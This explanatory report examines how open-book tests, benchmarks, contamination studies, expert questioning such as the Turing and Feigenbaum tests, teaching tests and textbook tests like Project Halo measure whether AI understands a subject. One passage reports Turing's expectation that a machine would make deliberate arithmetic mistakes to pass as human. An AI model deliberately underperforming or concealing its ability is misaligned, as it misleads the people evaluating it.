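# Open-Book Tests and Expert Questioning as Measures of Subject Understanding in AI

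## What open-book and open-ended tests are, and what understanding a subject means

Open-book tests and expert questioning are two ways to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system understands a subject or only recalls answers about it. A game theory student who only recalls answers may be able to recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player would do better by changing strategy alone. A student who understands the subject can also find the equilibria of a game that the course never covered and explain what happens to them when a payoff changes.

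Suppose a tram ticket costs 2, and a passenger caught without one pays the city a fine of 20. Each check costs the tram company 1, and the company earns a fixed reward of 5 for every fare-dodger it catches. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because passengers pay if the company always checks, checking wastes money if passengers always pay, and passengers dodge if nobody checks. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. The company checks with the probability q at which dodging costs as much on average as a ticket, 20q = 2, so q = 1/10. Passengers dodge with the probability p at which a check just pays for itself, 5p = 1, so p = 1/5. If the fine doubles to 40, a fifth of passengers still dodge, though most people expect fewer to, because p depends only on the company's payoffs, which have not changed. The company just checks half as often. The second student can work out and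 explain this answer, which takes more than reciting the definition.

The AI systems in this report are mostly language models, programs that learn from a vast amount of text (their training data) to predict the next word and can then answer questions in ordinary prose. Anything a model reads after training must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time. When a library is too long for the window, developers use retrieval, in which a search program finds passages in the library and gives them to the model as it answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. When a good answer can be worded in different ways, graders often use a rubric, a written list of what the answer must contain. The grader may itself be a language model, called a model judge.

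Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, when a developer collects web pages that include the test or a blog post discussing it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, also list deliberate inclusion by developers who want to rank higher on a leaderboard as a cause.

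### Two designs and four kinds of test

In an open-book test, the system may consult a supplied text while it answers. In a closed-book test, it has only what it learned in training. An open-ended question asks for a free-form answer, without a list of options. Whether a test is open-book is independent of whether its questions are open-ended, though people tend to confuse the two. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026), a study of how AI systems handle long documents, includes tasks that supply the full text of a book with multiple-choice questions, and others that supply a book and ask for an answer of one or a few words. Both kinds of task are open-book, and would become closed-book if the book were removed.

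All four combinations were in use in 2026. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) covers the closed-book multiple-choice example below, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* covers both examples in the open-ended column. Both organisations test models from many developers.

| | Fixed answers | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | GPQA Diamond: 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each | HealthBench: 5,000 conversations about health, each of which the model continues with a reply that a model judge marks by rubric |
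| Open-book | Multiple-choice questions on a book, with the whole book supplied | GDP.pdf: 100 professional tasks that depend on long documents, marked by rubric |

A benchmark can have "open book" in its name and still be given as a closed-book test. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes OpenBookQA as asking elementary science questions whose answers require combining a supplied science fact with common knowledge. But in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) print a prompt for it that contains only questions and options, not the supplied fact, so their version is a closed-book test.

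"Open-ended" answers also range from a single word to a long report. The most open-ended form of testing is expert questioning, in which a specialist sets the questions, may follow up, and judges the answers, as in an oral examination. None of the four tests in the table allows a follow-up. Even in HealthBench, the conversation is written in advance and the model adds one reply.

### Why attention moved away from closed-book multiple choice

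For years the standard way to measure a model's knowledge was closed-book multiple choice. The best-known test of this kind is MMLU, with some 16,000 questions on 57 subjects from anatomy to world history. GPQA Diamond, a harder successor, has 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one in three non-experts did. In Vals AI's table of September 1, 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the top score, 95.45%, and 26 models score above 90%. GPT-4o, a leading model of May 2024, scored 50.25%. Each question is worth about half a point, so first and tenth place are only four or five questions apart. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

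Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index three days later for the same reason. It had already removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in January, as VentureBeat reported. By version 5.0.1, the index combined nine tests, none of them multiple choice.

High scores may mean that the models know the science, but the multiple-choice format makes it hard to tell. One sample question on Vals AI's page gives two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which energy difference would let an observer distinguish them clearly. A short-lived state has a spread of energies, here roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so the difference has to be well above that. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. Anyone who guesses that a bigger gap is easier to see will pick 10⁻⁴ and be right, without calculating anything or knowing why lifetime matters.

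Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, adds to the problem. Qin and colleagues looked for it in four public base models, which have been through only the first and largest stage of training. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted another question from the same test as leaked only if the model wrote it out with its options and correct answer, and it appeared nowhere in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA this way, 34.6% of GPQA's main set and 6.9% of MMLU. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA's main set and almost nothing from MMLU.

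The researchers then rescored everything with leaked items marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which took it from first of the four models to last, while the DeepSeek and Tencent models lost 1.5 and 1.3 points. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might well have solved some of the leaked items without having memorized them. It also misses any leaked material that a model absorbed but didn't recite. All four are open models, so the result doesn't show that any system at the top of Vals AI's table memorized test items. It does show that two models with similar scores can have reached them in very different ways.

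Weaker evidence of contamination is more common, and people often read too much into it. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found 13.8% of them there with their answers. They also reworded about a hundred questions so that key terms appeared only indirectly, and the average accuracy of six older models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Memorised wording could explain that drop, but some of what looks like contamination is just sensitivity to wording. GPT-4o, one of the six, did better on plain paraphrases than on the originals, 67.7% against 58.8%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports more generally that models often pass a paraphrase after failing the original, which memorisation cannot explain. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, concludes, rightly it seems, that contamination can rarely be ruled out and that this weakens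 any inference from score to ability.

Changing the format only partly solves this problem, because free-form answers leak as easily as lettered ones. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems that a model answers by writing code, yet ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of it together with the reference solutions. Questions and texts that the model cannot have seen do protect a test, which is why Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test material in its index to 40% when it dropped GPQA Diamond.

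The same update added GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks from the company Surge AI that draw on 4,592 pages of professional documents. A model passes a task only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. The best score at that point was 33.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Much of the gap between that score and 95% on GPQA Diamond comes from the scoring rule. The tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, about 13 each, and a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the rest, would pass about a third of the tasks.

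### What research on human students found

Schools and universities have argued about open-book examinations for decades, and their research has not settled whether open-book or closed-book examinations measure understanding better. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies. Students took longer over open-book papers. In the studies that compared marks, students tended to score higher in closed-book examinations, particularly where they had prepared more for them. The review found no case for relying on either format alone.

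In contrast, a later analysis, *STEM exam performance* (Mizori, Sadiq and colleagues, 2024), pooled eight studies of university science and medical students and found that open-book marks were about six points higher than closed-book marks. Results varied so much between the studies that the average means little, and the researchers inferred that the two formats probably test different competencies.

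Davies, McLean and colleagues' *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (2021) is the most useful study here because it separates kinds of question. It compared second-year medical students at Imperial College London who sat a closed-book exam in 2019 with those who sat an open-book exam, with internet access, in 2020. The average mark rose from 72% to 86%. Marks rose by 15.7 points on questions that needed only recall and by 14.0 points on questions that called for understanding or application. The researchers had predicted that recall questions would gain more, but the difference was small. Either the open book helped students understand, or they could look up more of the "understanding" questions than the examiners thought. The two exams shared only 16 of 128 questions. Nobody supervised the second one, so collusion may also have contributed to the rise.

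Much of the remaining research is about how taking a test affects later memory. *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes* (Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, 2019), a field experiment, found that students who had answered weekly questions without their notes did better on a surprise test and on the final exam. Permzadian and Cho also report slower forgetting after closed-book tests in *Does the Format of an Assessment Affect Learning?* (2025), but their separate meta-analysis of 3,499 students, *Does Test Format Affect Learning?* (2025), found no significant difference in learning overall. Little of this carries over to machines, because students learn by taking a test, while answering questions ordinarily doesn't change a language model's stored parameters.

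### Three claims and two accounts of understanding

A good result might support any of three claims, each of which requires different evidence: that the system answers this kind of question reliably, that it can learn and use new material in the field, or that it understands the field.

Suppose a model solves all fifty of a set of small games like the tram line. If the games are a fair sample and none was in the training data, its true success rate is very probably above 94%. That is good evidence of reliability, but a short program that applied the same two equations every time would score as well. To test whether the model can learn, a tester would give it a chapter on an unfamiliar idea in game theory and set problems that need the chapter, ideally also giving the same problems without the chapter for comparison. To show understanding, the model should also be able to explain why the larger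 fine doesn't change the rate of dodging, and notice when the analysis stops applying, for example because most passengers would be ashamed to dodge at any price. One proposed framework for testing understanding sorts an examiner's questions into what, why and counterfactual questions.

A test score can show that a system answers reliably without showing that it understands the subject. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, an article by Ananya in *Science News*, describes an example. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested common sense by asking systems to work out what a pronoun refers to, and RoBERTa, an early language model, had scored above 80% on it in some cases. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues turned the sentences into nonsense, so that a person could only guess and would get about 50% right. RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, because word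 associations were giving answers away. A model's score on a fair sample of unseen questions does tell us how it is likely to do on the next one, so Elazar goes too far in concluding that doing well on a dataset shows only that a model does well on that dataset. But Elazar is right that it doesn't show understanding. We can usually infer understanding from a person's score, because people get a subject wrong in familiar ways and teachers write questions to catch them. A machine may get it wrong in some way no human would and still pass those questions, which researchers call potemkin understanding.

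Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. One family of accounts describes it as an inner grasp of how facts depend on one another. Höhl (2024) points out in *Scientific Understanding* that knowledge can come in isolated pieces. She can know that she has blond hair without knowing any genetics, but understanding why she has it requires connecting that fact with others. Christoph Kelp's account centers on these connections. Hubert and Malfatti (2023) illustrate his view in *Towards Ideal Understanding* with someone who can explain a cannonball's fall by both Newton's law of gravitation and the conservation of energy, but still lacks some understanding because they don't see that one follows from the other. For Kareem Khalifa, a person understands something better as they grasp more of its explanations and how those explanations relate to one another.

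Rival accounts treat understanding as an ability. Henk de Regt holds that scientists gain understanding through theories that are intelligible to them, meaning theories they can use easily, for instance by seeing roughly what will happen without a detailed calculation. Höhl also considers understanding an ability, but one tied to knowledge. Hubert and Malfatti object that a person can be skilled in using a theory without believing it. For example, someone could become an expert astrologer while believing that astrology is a fantasy. This person would have an ability but would not understand why things happen to people.

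Both sides can accept that understanding comes in degrees, which is already a problem for any test with a pass mark. They disagree about what the answers show. If understanding is an ability, an examiner who sets varied enough tasks observes it directly, and the remaining dispute is over how many tasks are needed and how varied they must be. If understanding is an inner grasp, the answers are only evidence of it, and the examiner also needs some reason to think that nothing short of grasp could have produced them.

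## The case for questioning by experts

Teachers can't observe a student's grasp of chemistry directly, so they judge it by what the student can answer, explain and work out. After enough good answers, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the student understands. Supporters of expert questioning argue that the same standard should apply to machines. Anyone who accepts such answers from a person but rejects them from a machine needs to identify a relevant difference between the two.

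In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing argued that questioning can test understanding. The article proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing pointed out that examiners already use a one-player version, the viva voce or oral examination, to find out whether someone "really understands something or has 'learnt it parrot fashion'".

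Turing imagined an interrogator questioning a machine about a sonnet it has written, which opens with Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, which is right, since the line would be a syllable short. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Asked about Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, the machine agrees that he reminds it of Christmas in a way. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

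Someone who had learned the poem and a page of notes by heart might manage the first answer. The last one is much harder to prepare, because the question arises only from the answers before it. If an examiner has twenty sensible things to ask at each turn, a conversation of ten turns can go about ten trillion ways, and no student has memorised a reply for each. (A lookup table that did hold them all is conceivable, and philosophers have built an objection on it.)

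Turing was replying to Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, taken strictly, this standard would mean we could know that a machine thinks only by being the machine, and that nobody could know that other people think. In practice people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". This reply works well against a critic who demands certainty, but less well against one who says that other people have brains like ours. That similarity is some evidence about what lies behind their answers, and we don't have it for a machine. The best response to this critic is probably that an examiner should ask a machine more questions than a person, and stranger ones, but shouldn't ignore its answers altogether.

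### The Feigenbaum Test

The interrogator in Turing's test may ask about anything, from poetry to arithmetic. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (2003), Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a version limited to expert subjects. He had worked since 1965 on expert systems, programs that solve hard problems in one field using knowledge that people have coded into them.

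The organisers of a Feigenbaum Test choose three fields of natural science, engineering or medicine, for example astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the two hidden players are the computer and a member of the US National Academies. The judge, another Academy member from the same field, sets problems and asks for answers, explanations and theories, much as one would with a colleague, then says which player is the human. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of Academy members to improve the statistics. They can also restrict the conversation to the field's jargon, so that a machine doesn't fail because its everyday English is poor. The computer passes if the judge cannot reliably tell it from the human in one of the three fields.

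Feigenbaum chose to test depth in a field because he thought breadth was harder to build. Human intelligence has many dimensions, and the judge in Turing's test has to combine them into one verdict. A machine that matched Einstein at inventing physical theories would fail if it was bad at ordinary language. Ordinary conversation also draws on a huge store of everyday knowledge, and Feigenbaum considered building that store the main bottleneck in AI. He set a separate challenge of having machines build it by reading textbooks. Computer scientists were much better at building machines that reason, so he made the quality of reasoning, "that which distinguishes the Einstein from you and me", the target of his test.

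Language models instead acquired breadth first, by training on text about nearly everything. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a 2026 study in which people often could not tell leading models from humans in Turing's game, although the models did far worse without instructions to play a persona. Ordinary judges are no longer much of an obstacle, so an expert judge now looks like the more demanding part of Feigenbaum's proposal.

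His pass rule is weaker than it looks, however, because a judge who fails to tell the players apart may just have had too few rounds. Shieber (2004), introducing a collection of writings on the Turing test, explains that one round means nothing because the judge has to pick one player even when both are people. Suppose each field gets ten rounds. Someone guessing gets eight or more right 5.5% of the time and nine or more right 1% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard a judge must get nine to count as reliable. A judge who can spot the machine three times in four will reach nine only 24% of the time. All three judges will do so about 1.5% of the time, so a machine that experts usually unmask would pass more than 98% of the time. With a hundred rounds in each field it would almost always fail, as it should, but that would take a lot of Academy members' time.

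Resemblance to a human is also a problematic goal. Turing expected a machine playing his game to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would give it away. Feigenbaum noticed the same difficulty with an "ultraintelligent" computer, which would be easy to pick out because it would offer theories that no human had yet reached. Passing is some evidence of expert reasoning, but a machine may fail only because it is too fast, too tidy or too good. Shieber also points out that a developer can't learn from a failure what was missing, and that there is no useful notion of nearly passing. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports on an article in *Science* that proposes dropping imitation as a yardstick for AI altogether. An ordinary oral examination doesn't depend on resemblance, because the examiner knows who the candidate is and marks the answers.

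### Questions at three levels

To mark the answers, examiners need a view about which ones show understanding. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) offers one for science. Henk de Regt, who co-wrote the paper, treats understanding as an ability, and the framework extends his account.

Barman and colleagues begin by defending the use of behaviour to judge understanding. Some critics say that language models cannot understand because they only guess the next word, or because they work nothing like a brain. Barman and colleagues reply that it is unclear why different mechanisms couldn't produce understanding, and that examiners rarely inspect the mechanism in people either. They also argue that understanding isn't a kind of knowledge, because knowledge has to be true, whereas scientists understand a great deal through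 idealised models that are strictly false. What counts as understanding also varies with the period and the discipline. Understanding requires both facts and skill in using them, and an examiner can observe that skill.

De Regt's own account has two criteria. First, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is internally consistent. Second, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. This second criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and it suits mathematical theories best. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) argues that anyone can test it objectively within a given context, even though it may sound subjective because a theory that one group finds easy may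 baffle another. For example, one can check whether a group of physicists can say roughly what will happen.

Barman and colleagues turn this yes-or-no account into one of degree. An agent understands a phenomenon to the extent that it has a sufficiently complete representation of it, can produce consistent and empirically adequate explanations of it, and can draw a broad range of correct and relevant counterfactual inferences about it. They propose to measure these with what-questions, why-questions and counterfactual questions (which they call w-questions). In practice, having a representation means answering what-questions correctly, though the word is odd in an account that rejects inner states as the standard.

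Take a half-kilogram weight hanging from a light spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre.

A what-question might be "What does the stiffness mean?" The answer is that each extra half newton of pull stretches the spring by another centimetre. Another might be "What is the period?", the time the weight takes to bob down and up once. The formula T = 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k the stiffness, gives 2π√(0.5/50), or about 0.63 seconds. Barman and colleagues let the agent get such facts from memory, a database or the internet, so this level of the test could just as well be open-book.

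Why-questions come in several forms. A plain one is why a weight on a spring keeps bobbing instead of stopping at its rest position. At that point the spring's pull balances gravity, so no net force slows the weight, which is moving at its fastest and overshoots. Past that point the two forces no longer balance, and the difference drives the weight back. A contrastive question is about why one thing happens and not another, such as why a large oscillation takes the same time as a small one and not longer. When the weight starts twice as far from its rest position, twice the force acts on it at each corresponding point, so it covers double the distance at double the speed. A resemblance question is about what two things have in common. A weight on a spring and a pendulum making small swings both keep steady time because the force towards the rest position grows in proportion to the distance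 from it. An examiner can vary the contrasts and comparisons almost without end, which makes memorised explanations less useful.

The simplest counterfactual questions change a number. If the spring were four times as stiff, the period would halve, to 0.31 seconds. If someone cut the spring in half and hung the weight from one piece, the period would fall to 0.44 seconds, because half a spring is twice as stiff as the whole. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the weight would stretch the spring by 1.6 centimetres instead of 9.8. The period would stay the same, because gravity affects where the weight rests but not how strongly the spring returns it there.

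Other counterfactual questions change something outside the model, and here Barman and colleagues ask what would happen if the spring broke. The weight would go into free fall with the velocity it had at that moment, so it would rise a little first if the spring broke on the upstroke. A candidate who knows only the formula can answer the question about a stiffer spring, and also the one about the Moon, since gravity doesn't appear in the formula. But the formula doesn't explain what happens when the spring breaks. Setting the stiffness to zero makes the period infinite, and the candidate has to recognise that this means the weight no longer bobs.

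An examiner can go further and change the laws of physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three invented or historical systems of mechanics. In the easiest, force equals mass times velocity rather than mass times acceleration. The weight on the spring wouldn't bob in such a world. It would drift back to its rest position and stop, because with no net force there it would have no speed. In the hardest, which altered four areas of physics, the models made 60 numerical predictions. They never got the direction of a change wrong, but in 23 cases the size of the change followed from ordinary physics, not from the rules they had been given.

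This result bears on De Regt's second criterion. An examiner who asked only for qualitative consequences would have found nothing wrong with those answers, but checking the numbers showed that in more than a third of them the model had used real-world physics instead. An examiner therefore needs to ask both kinds of question. Numerical questions are perhaps more necessary with a machine than with a physicist, for whom a rough answer without calculation is better evidence of understanding.

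Barman and colleagues addressed the objection that counterfactual questions would be enough. They agreed that an agent that can answer these should also be able to answer why-questions, but argued that the lower levels are worth keeping because they show how far a weaker agent has got. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) suggests a better reason to keep them. It had 11 models run experiments in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. It scored their predictions of how objects would move separately from their explanations, which a model judge graded. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Predicting what will happen in a new situation is very close to answering a counterfactual question, so an agent can apparently do well at the top level while doing less well at the one below.

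The proposed scoring is a little worrying because it can give the same total to agents with different kinds of understanding. Barman and colleagues would weight the questions and count the correct answers, with pass marks that depend on the purpose. Suppose there are ten questions at each level, worth one, two and three points. An agent that answers every what- and why-question but no counterfactual question scores 30 out of 60, and so does an agent that answers half the questions at each level. The first has learned the textbook explanations but can't use them, while the second has a patchy grasp of everything. The published results should include a separate score for each level to show this difference.

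To guard against rote learning, the proposal also calls for experts in each field to write the questions, vary their format and difficulty, repeat the test, and keep the answers off the internet. Even so, a written list of questions is less flexible than Turing's interrogator. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) notes that chess served as a proxy for understanding for nearly fifty years, until machines mastered it and researchers moved on to another task. Any fixed test may lose its value as a proxy in the same way. A live examiner can change the task during the examination when an answer sounds too smooth.

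### Teaching as a test

Examiners can mark answers only if they know what a good answer looks like, which is a problem if a machine discovers something that no expert yet understands. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) proposed having the machine teach the discovery to someone.

Krenn and colleagues start from an imaginary oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment. They argue that it would not satisfy scientists, who also want to see how the predictions arise and to use the ideas elsewhere. They give two conditions, either of which they consider sufficient for saying that a machine has gained scientific understanding. The first, which follows De Regt, is that the machine recognises a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and uses them in a new context. The second is that it can pass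 its understanding on to a human expert. They say scientists recognise new understanding in one another in the same way, by coming to share it.

In one proposed test, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations of nontrivial points in various contexts, the teacher has understanding.

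Barman and colleagues raise three objections. The first is that the test confuses understanding with teaching, since an excellent physicist with a hopeless student would fail. This objection is weaker than it sounds because Krenn and colleagues offer the test as a sufficient condition for understanding, so a failed lesson leaves open whether the teacher understands the subject.

The second objection is much more serious, because a teacher could pass without understanding anything. If the teacher is wrong and the student learns the mistake, their explanations will be equally bad and the referee won't find a difference. For example, a teacher might explain that heavier weights bob faster on a spring because gravity pulls harder on them, and the student might repeat this. Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the machine's explanation is true, arguing that false theories can also give understanding.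 That is fair for Newton's theory of gravity, which is false in detail but still predicts the tides. But the teacher's theory gives wrong answers about every spring, so this argument doesn't show that the teacher understands springs.

Barman and colleagues also find the test too vague to run. It doesn't specify which contexts the referee should try or what counts as equal quality, so the verdict depends on who the referee is. Krenn and colleagues concede that the test will sometimes give no clear result.

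The proposed replacement drops the referee's comparison. The student takes a test, has the lessons, and then takes a second test on the same material with different questions. The rise in score indicates how well the teacher conveyed the subject. The teacher takes a separate test. If a student goes from 6 out of 20 to 15 out of 20, the student has clearly learned something. To attribute the gain to the lessons, though, the experimenters would need a second student who took both tests without any lessons, because taking a test can itself teach people something.

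A forum post from around 2017, *True understanding comes from passing exams*, had already suggested a safeguard against teaching to the test. In the proposed test, an AI system teaches a human student, and the organisers then draw a single yes-or-no question at random from an enormous set. The set contains the negation of every question, so always answering "no" is no better than guessing. With a million questions in the set, a student who had memorised a thousand answers and guessed the rest would be right 50.05% of the time. To do much better, the student has to learn a way to work out the answers.

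The revised test is easier to run and score than the original, but it drops the most interesting part, which is the use of teaching as evidence of understanding. A good textbook can also raise a student's score from 6 to 15 without understanding physics. In Barman and colleagues' version, the evidence about the teacher's understanding comes entirely from the teacher's own answers to expert questions. Krenn and colleagues could reply that a teacher who notices why a student is confused and finds a better explanation is doing something no textbook does. Neither test scores that directly, although a transcript of the lessons would show it.

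### What researchers had built or run by late 2026

In 2024, Barman and colleagues called for a Scientific Understanding Benchmark, a collection of expert-written tests, but nobody appears to have built it. In January 2025, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2025), including De Regt, still found no benchmark aimed specifically at scientific understanding in *Large Physics Models*. De Regt was still exploring how to measure understanding in AI and humans by a common standard when Middlebrooks (2025) interviewed him that November for *Does AI understand what it produces?*. The delay may be partly because the proposal asks every scientific community to write and maintain its own questions.

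*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends the proposal to artefacts, with questions about changes to a device's design as well as to its circumstances. The closest working test may be WhatIfBench, introduced in *The Illusion of What If* (2026). It has 220 open-ended counterfactual questions, 113 of them in science and technology, each with its own rubric. The rubrics don't prescribe a single correct conclusion, and the scoring covers the causal steps as well as the final answer. WhatIfBench corresponds to the top level of Barman and colleagues' scheme, but it lacks the two lower levels and an examiner who can ask follow-up questions.

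No full Feigenbaum Test seems to have taken place either. The closest studies lack the hidden human or the questioning. *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2026) assessed six AI systems on high-temperature superconductivity, but without a hidden human. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies in which people tried to spot AI-generated material without questioning its source, several with professional judges. Experienced coaches often couldn't tell AI training plans from human ones, spine surgeons couldn't tell who had written applicants' personal statements, and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice from experts' advice. The studies of coaches and surgeons had only six and eight participants, too few to detect any but the most obvious differences.

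The study most like Feigenbaum's is *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), which used eight real research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did each of three AI models from mid-2025. Four senior physicists then read all 32 plans without knowing who had written them. They correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. Random guessing would equal or beat the lowest score, 19 plans out of 32, about one time in five. Under a rule as lenient as Feigenbaum's, where one judge doing that poorly is enough, the AI models would have passed.

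The same physicists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51, so they rated the two about equally even though they could usually tell them apart. Many of their clues were stylistic. A plan seemed human if it cited papers by author and year or used odd jargon such as "donuts", and AI-written if it looked "too clean". Other clues were scientific, such as irrelevant methods and implausibly round timelines. A judge in a live Feigenbaum Test would ask about these scientific details, which isn't possible with only a written plan.

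## The case for testing on a textbook

An oral exam tests what a candidate understands at the time, but a model trained on much of the internet may have already seen the examiner's questions, or very similar ones. A textbook test avoids this problem by giving the system a text it has never seen and setting work that the text makes possible. Supporters argue that if the system fails without the text and succeeds with it, it has shown that it can come to understand something. Stored answers can't explain the success, because the system had no chance to learn them before the test.

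Suppose the text is a chapter on the inheritance law of an invented country. The youngest child inherits the house and pays each of the parent's other living children a tenth of its value. If the youngest child has already died, that child's own youngest child takes their place. A question at the end of the chapter describes a woman who dies and leaves a house worth 300,000. Her two elder children are alive, but her youngest has died, leaving two daughters. The younger daughter gets the house and owes her aunt and uncle 30,000 each. Her elder sister gets nothing, because she isn't one of the dead woman's children. The chapter never mentions such a family, and real law would be a poor guide, since in many countries the sisters would share their parent's portion.

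The answers must not be stated in any one paragraph of the textbook, or the test measures only the ability to search. This may have happened with some of the "understanding" questions in the open-book exam at Imperial College.

A textbook test also makes it much less plausible that a machine is using a table of prepared replies, which could in principle get it through a conversation. The table would need entries for every chapter that anyone might write. If the examiner finished the chapter last night, the only practical way to answer is to work from it. A simple program written for these three inheritance rules could do that too, so one chapter proves little. But we would normally say that a law student who could do it with chapter after chapter, on any branch of the law, understood how law works. The argument best supports the claim that a system can learn and use new material, and it supports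 the claim of understanding to the extent that the chapters vary and the questions go beyond them.

### Reddy's challenge and Feigenbaum's version

Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, posed the challenge of reading a chapter of a textbook and answering the questions at the back. Feigenbaum quoted this challenge in the same article that proposed the Feigenbaum Test. It is attractive because textbook authors have already written the questions and pitched them at someone who has just read the chapter. It is also how people get most of their education.

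Feigenbaum wanted a machine to build a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules in a formal language, by reading. People would first encode by hand what a novice knows, taking it from a respected elementary text such as an introduction to molecular biology. Programmers would then write software that reads the "next" text in the field and adds its contents to the novice's knowledge. Starting with a novice makes sense because nobody can learn from an advanced text without already knowing something. A system's earlier knowledge is therefore an objection to a textbook test only if it already includes the answers, since every student brings some knowledge to the book.

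People could help the machine read by answering its queries about the language, adding a concept it had missed, or correcting a "misunderstanding" in the knowledge base. But their changes could not exceed ten percent of the symbolic structures (facts and rules) in the finished knowledge base. Feigenbaum chose the figure to make the work about ten times faster, but a cap also protects the test, since without one the helpers could do all the understanding themselves. A flat percentage is only a rough safeguard, because the ten percent could include every central definition, which would be most of the subject.

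Feigenbaum would measure progress by how well the machine performed after its reading, first at the level of someone finishing a college major, then a master's degree, then a doctorate, and finally in the Feigenbaum Test. A machine that got that far would then read the field's new literature with less help and retake the test every two years.

He saw that engineers, unlike teachers of people, can open the knowledge base at any time and look at what the reading has changed. Engineers have mostly lost this advantage with language models, because the models' knowledge is spread over billions of numbers and nobody can tell which tenth of it came from a helper.

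### Project Halo

The first serious attempt at something like Reddy's challenge began in October 2002. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. *Project Halo Update* recounts that, for a pilot study, Vulcan asked AI experts to represent 70 pages from the Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry syllabus and build systems that could answer questions on them. AP chemistry is a first-year college course that American students can take in high school. It suited the pilot because the 70 pages were fairly self-contained and didn't require a machine to read diagrams.

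Three teams had four months to encode the material. SRI International, working with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin, had four chemists condense the 70 pages to 35, and engineers then turned those into about 150 laws and 65 terms. The German company Ontoprise had its engineers learn the chemistry themselves. Cycorp added chemistry to Cyc, its large store of general knowledge.

Vulcan then locked the systems away and released 100 new questions, half of them multiple choice and half needing written answers in several parts. Three chemistry professors marked every system's paper. Each of the 168 answer parts could earn one point for correctness and another for the explanation, so even a multiple-choice answer needed an explanation for full credit. Requiring explanations is a good defence against guessing, but most later benchmarks have dropped it.

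Most graders gave all three systems more than 40% for correctness, comparable to a 3 on the AP's five-point scale, on which the average human candidate got 2.82. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise scored about 70% and Cycorp slightly over 50%. All three systems scored lower on their explanations than on their answers. Cycorp's explanations included so many trivial steps that the chemistry was hard to find, and some ran to more than 16 pages.

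The questions that all three systems failed to answer are more informative than the scores. One question was about the difference between the subscript 3 in HNO₃, which means three oxygen atoms in each molecule, and a 3 written in front of the formula, which means three molecules. The systems had enough knowledge to work out the difference but no method for comparing the two.

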